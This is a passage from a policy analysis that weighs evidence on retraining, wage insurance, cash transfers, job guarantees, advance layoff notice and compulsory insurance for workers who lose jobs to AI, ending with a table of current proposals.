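Hyman (2018) tested whether retraining pays in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, using the fact that some officials who decided on applications for Trade Adjustment Assistance were more lenient than others. Similar groups of laid-off workers could therefore get different decisions depending on who handled their case. In data on about 300,000 workers, those who retrained gave up around $10,000 in income during the course but were about $50,000 ahead after ten years. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more.

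But by the tenth year, retrained workers earned no more per year than similar workers who hadn't retrained. The gains faded only in states where courses were short, and Hyman suspects that the skills taught in those courses went out of date. AI could make skills go out of date faster.

An earlier evaluation was much more negative. In 2012, the research company Mathematica found that the programme cost society $53,802 more per participant than it gave back, according to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), a report from the American think tank Equitable Growth. But Mathematica followed participants for only four years, and many finished their courses during the Great Recession. It also compared them with other unemployed people, who may have had better prospects to begin with. Hyman's result is more credible, but his estimate of the annual return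 on the programme's costs ranges from 0% to 9.1%, so the programme may only have broken even.

He didn't measure wellbeing either. A course might restore some of the routine and company that Jahoda described, but it might also disappoint workers a second time if they don't find a job afterwards. *The Impact of Economic Recessions on Depression, Anxiety, and Trauma-Related Disorders* summarises a study of 24 European countries in which rising unemployment increased male suicides less where governments spent more on employment programmes. This is weak evidence for retraining, because such programmes also include job search help and subsidised work, and countries that spend more on them differ in other ways.

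*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) suggests, based on data from Virginia, that wage insurance and retraining may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. A worker who doesn't trust herself to choose the right retraining course may therefore not lose much by taking wage insurance instead.

### Cash or a job?

If unemployed people suffer mainly because they are short of money and can't plan ahead, a reliable payment should help them about as much as a job would. Finland's basic income experiment tested part of this idea. In 2017 and 2018, the government paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month, which they could keep if they found work. In a survey near the end of the experiment, the recipients rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10 on average, against 6.8 for other unemployed people. The payment was close to what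 they would have received in basic benefits, so if the difference is real, it probably came from a secure income with fewer conditions, as Fryer's account would predict. But only 31% of the recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered the survey, and those who did may have been unusual.

An American trial by the nonprofit OpenResearch was larger but less relevant to displacement. OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. The larger payment reduced stress and improved mental health in the first year, but these gains disappeared by the second. Many recipients had jobs throughout, so the trial mostly shows what extra money does for people on low pay.

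In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) compared cash with work, which neither trial did. They randomly divided 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who aren't legally allowed to take formal jobs, into three groups. One received nothing, one received weekly cash, and one was paid the same amount for work. Psychosocial wellbeing improved substantially more in the work group than in the cash group. In an earlier version of the paper, Hussam and colleagues report that cash alone brought no improvement, even though each weekly payment was more than twice recipients' savings, and that the benefits of work were concentrated among men.

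This is the clearest evidence that a job benefits people beyond its pay, since both groups received the same amount. It is less clear how far the finding applies elsewhere, because Hussam and colleagues ran their study in camps where restrictions on movement left many people with nothing to do. The claims handler could at least see friends, volunteer or take a course.

Of the refugees who had been given work, 66% were willing to continue for a while without pay. They recognised the value of working, but only after they had tried it, so this doesn't show whether someone who has been jobless for a year would foresee how much better a job would make her feel.

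From 2020 to 2024, the Austrian employment service tried a similar idea in Marienthal, where Jahoda had studied mass unemployment ninety years earlier. It guaranteed a job to everyone in the municipality who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, randomly assigned the first 62 people to start either straight away or four months later. Some found subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but most worked for a new social enterprise on projects such as gardening, carpentry and childcare.

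The table gives average scores in February 2021, when only the first group had started work. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| | Started first | Still waiting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Jahoda's benefits of work, including freedom from money worries | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Freedom from anxiety symptoms | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Freedom from depression symptoms | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
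| Social status | 0.59 | 0.60 | −0.01 |

The gain in wellbeing is large, equivalent to about one and a half points on a scale from 0 to 10. It is uncertain, because only 42 people answered the question, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to twice the estimate. The differences in anxiety and depression could easily be due to chance. People didn't rate their social status any higher, which is odd given how much of the harm of unemployment seems to come from breaking the norm to work. They did feel more recognised by others, so perhaps they valued having a job but didn't think a guaranteed one raised their position in society.

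Higher income may explain some of the improvement. The first group's average income was €392 a month higher, at €1,280 compared with €888. This difference would add about 0.7 points to life satisfaction, or nearly half of the gain, using HM Treasury's income coefficient, but only 0.1 points using Winkelmann and Winkelmann's much lower one.

Kasy and Lehner also compared participants with long-term unemployed people in similar towns and found that most of the benefits remained a year later, although only about a third of the people in those towns answered the survey. The programme temporarily raised the employment service's spending by 28%, and the participants' extra income matched the increase.

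Hardly any of this depended on forecasts. People became eligible by being out of work, and everyone offered a job after the preparatory training accepted it, although they could have declined without losing benefits. But the participants had been unemployed for an average of four and a half of the previous ten years. A recently laid-off claims handler might see a minimum-wage gardening job as a further step down.

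### Earlier warning

A worker who gets advance notice knows she will lose her job instead of having to guess. American employers must give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and Equitable Growth wants the government to encourage much longer warnings. She can use the time to cut her spending and to start looking for a new job while she is still employed, which should shorten her time out of work.

She may also spend the extra time worrying. Knabe and Rätzel estimate that, for men, worrying about losing a job lowered life satisfaction by between a quarter and a little over half as much as being unemployed. If so, 60 days of worry would cancel out the benefit of returning to work two to five weeks sooner, and a year's notice would have to shorten unemployment by three to seven months to offset the worry. These thresholds are probably too high, because fear may do less harm than the estimates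 suggest and some workers would have worried without the notice.

Evidence from actual layoffs is inconclusive about whether advance notice protects wellbeing. The Australian car workers had long notice and seemed to cope well, but they also had other support that could explain this. On balance, a few months' notice looks worthwhile, particularly for people who think a machine can't match the quality of their work, because they have worried the least about being replaced and have the most to learn from the warning.

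### When people misjudge the risk

Governments could leave workers to insure themselves against losing their jobs to AI, but a hypothetical insurance policy shows why that might fail. It pays £20,000 to anyone who loses a job within two years and is still out of work six months later. If 10% of workers lose their jobs and 30% of those are still jobless after six months, the average payout per worker is 0.10 × 0.30 × £20,000, or £600, so the insurer has to charge at least £600.

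| Worker | Expected chance of losing the job | Expected chance of still being jobless after six months | What the policy seems to be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about both | 10% | 30% | £600 |
| Too hopeful about both | 5% | 15% | £150 |
| Too gloomy about the job, too hopeful about finding another | 20% | 15% | £600 |
| Too gloomy about both | 20% | 60% | £2,400 |

The hopeful worker underestimates each probability by only half, but the errors multiply, so the insurance policy seems to cost four times what she expects to get back. She might still buy it if she strongly dislikes risk.

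Many workers would be in her position, since most people in Hartley and colleagues' survey who didn't use AI at work saw little risk to their jobs. Voluntary insurance would mostly attract the minority who fear losing theirs. If their fears are justified, the insurer has to raise the price, and more of the others will drop out. Hyman and colleagues think this is one likely reason why nobody sells wage insurance privately. If the workers' fears are unfounded, the insurance goes to people who won't need it.

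Voluntary retraining has the same weakness, and the study of Finnish employees suggested that even workers who see a threat may not act on it.

Enrolling everyone automatically, as ordinary unemployment insurance already does, avoids the problem. Letting people opt out would bring some of it back, because those who underestimate their risk would be the most likely to leave.

Workers' misjudgments about recovery call for a different policy. Their forecasts on the first day don't show who will need the most help, which becomes clearer the longer they are out of work. Support could therefore increase over time, for example from benefits alone to intensive help with job search and then to a guaranteed job.

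American wage insurance gave less support to workers who took longer to find a job. Its two-year period began when a worker's unemployment benefits ran out, usually after 26 weeks, whether or not she had found work. Someone who took 18 months to find a job had only a year of payments left, and someone who took two and a half years had none. This gave people a reason to find work quickly, but those who received the least support had probably lost the most wellbeing.

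### What automatic schemes cost

Waiting to see who stays jobless delays help for those who do. Someone who loses a point of life satisfaction and gets no extra help for nine months has already lost 0.75 WELLBYs, worth £9,750 at the central price. Helping everyone from the first day would avoid the delay but would spend most of the money on people who were about to find work anyway. Using a statistical model to decide who gets early help could be a compromise, since Kassenboehmer and Schatz's model predicted who would find work far better than unemployed people did. Such a model would still make mistakes, and a worker might reasonably resent being refused help because of a score.

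Support that rises over time can also reward people for staying out of work. This is a bigger risk with cash than with a job offer, which mostly appeals to people who want to work. Kasy and Lehner looked for signs that people in Marienthal were waiting for the nine-month mark, but the short-term unemployed left unemployment faster there than in the comparison towns. However, Marienthal is one small municipality, and the guaranteed jobs paid less than half the average local wage. People would be more tempted to wait for an offer good enough to appeal to a claims handler.

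Hyman points out that employers may also lay off more people once they know that the government will support those workers, though he doubts that the effect is large. A scheme that works for a few thousand workers may work less well when it covers a few million. If every displaced claims handler has a subsidy and applies for the same vacancies, some will get jobs only because others don't. Hyman and colleagues found that wage insurance pays for itself, but they accept that this finding doesn't account for such competition.

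Finally, compulsory schemes make workers pay for cover even when they face little risk. A roofer, for example, may be quite right that AI won't take his job. It is reasonable to charge him in order to protect people who can't judge their own risk, but the cost to him is real.

### Proposals for workers displaced by AI

Trade Adjustment Assistance is the obvious American model for helping these workers, but its record is not encouraging. It approved nobody in its first six years. Between 2004 and 2006 it covered about 130,000 workers a year, although imports from China may have eliminated as many as 2 million jobs in the early and middle 2000s. People could wait months or years for help while officials decided whether trade had caused their layoffs. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022, and according to Equitable Growth, the second Trump administration has proposed ending what remains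 of it.

Deciding whether AI caused a layoff would be harder still. If an insurer buys an AI system, loses a large client and cuts its claims department in the same year, nobody may be able to say which of these caused a claims handler to lose her job. The table lists some current ideas and the most closely related evidence for each.

| Proposal | Legal status | Closest evidence | What workers would have to predict |
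|---|---|---|---|
| Presume that workers in high-risk occupations qualify for help, and improve support for all displaced workers (Equitable Growth) | Principles published in March 2026 | Retraining and wage insurance raised earnings; no data on wellbeing | Little, except which training to choose |
| Extend Trade Adjustment Assistance to jobs lost to technology, using an official list of affected occupations (The Century Foundation) | Not adopted | The same, plus the old programme's failure to reach most workers | Which training to choose |
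| Make large employers report layoffs caused by AI (AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act) | Bill introduced in the US Senate in November 2025 | None on wellbeing | Their own risk, with better information |
| Increase support as national unemployment rises (Anthropic) | A company's policy framework, published in 2026 | Benefits seem to protect mental health | Little |
| Guarantee everyone a job | Discussed in the US Senate and the European Parliament in 2023 | Wellbeing rose in Marienthal | Little |

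Equitable Growth makes the strongest case for helping all displaced workers regardless of the cause. The report argues that it would be perverse to give a well-paid worker who loses a job to AI far more than a low-paid worker laid off for another reason. The wellbeing evidence also supports this approach, since it doesn't show that losing a job to a machine hurts more than losing one to a plant closure. Any extra help for AI displacement could then go to people who have to leave their occupation.

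Presumed eligibility would get money to people faster than a list that officials have to update, but both would miss someone who can't get hired as a trainee claims handler, because she hasn't lost a job. Of the policies above, only a job guarantee or an unconditional payment would reach her.

The 2025 US budget law made deep cuts to food assistance and to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Equitable Growth warns that these cuts will leave families with fewer options when someone loses a job.
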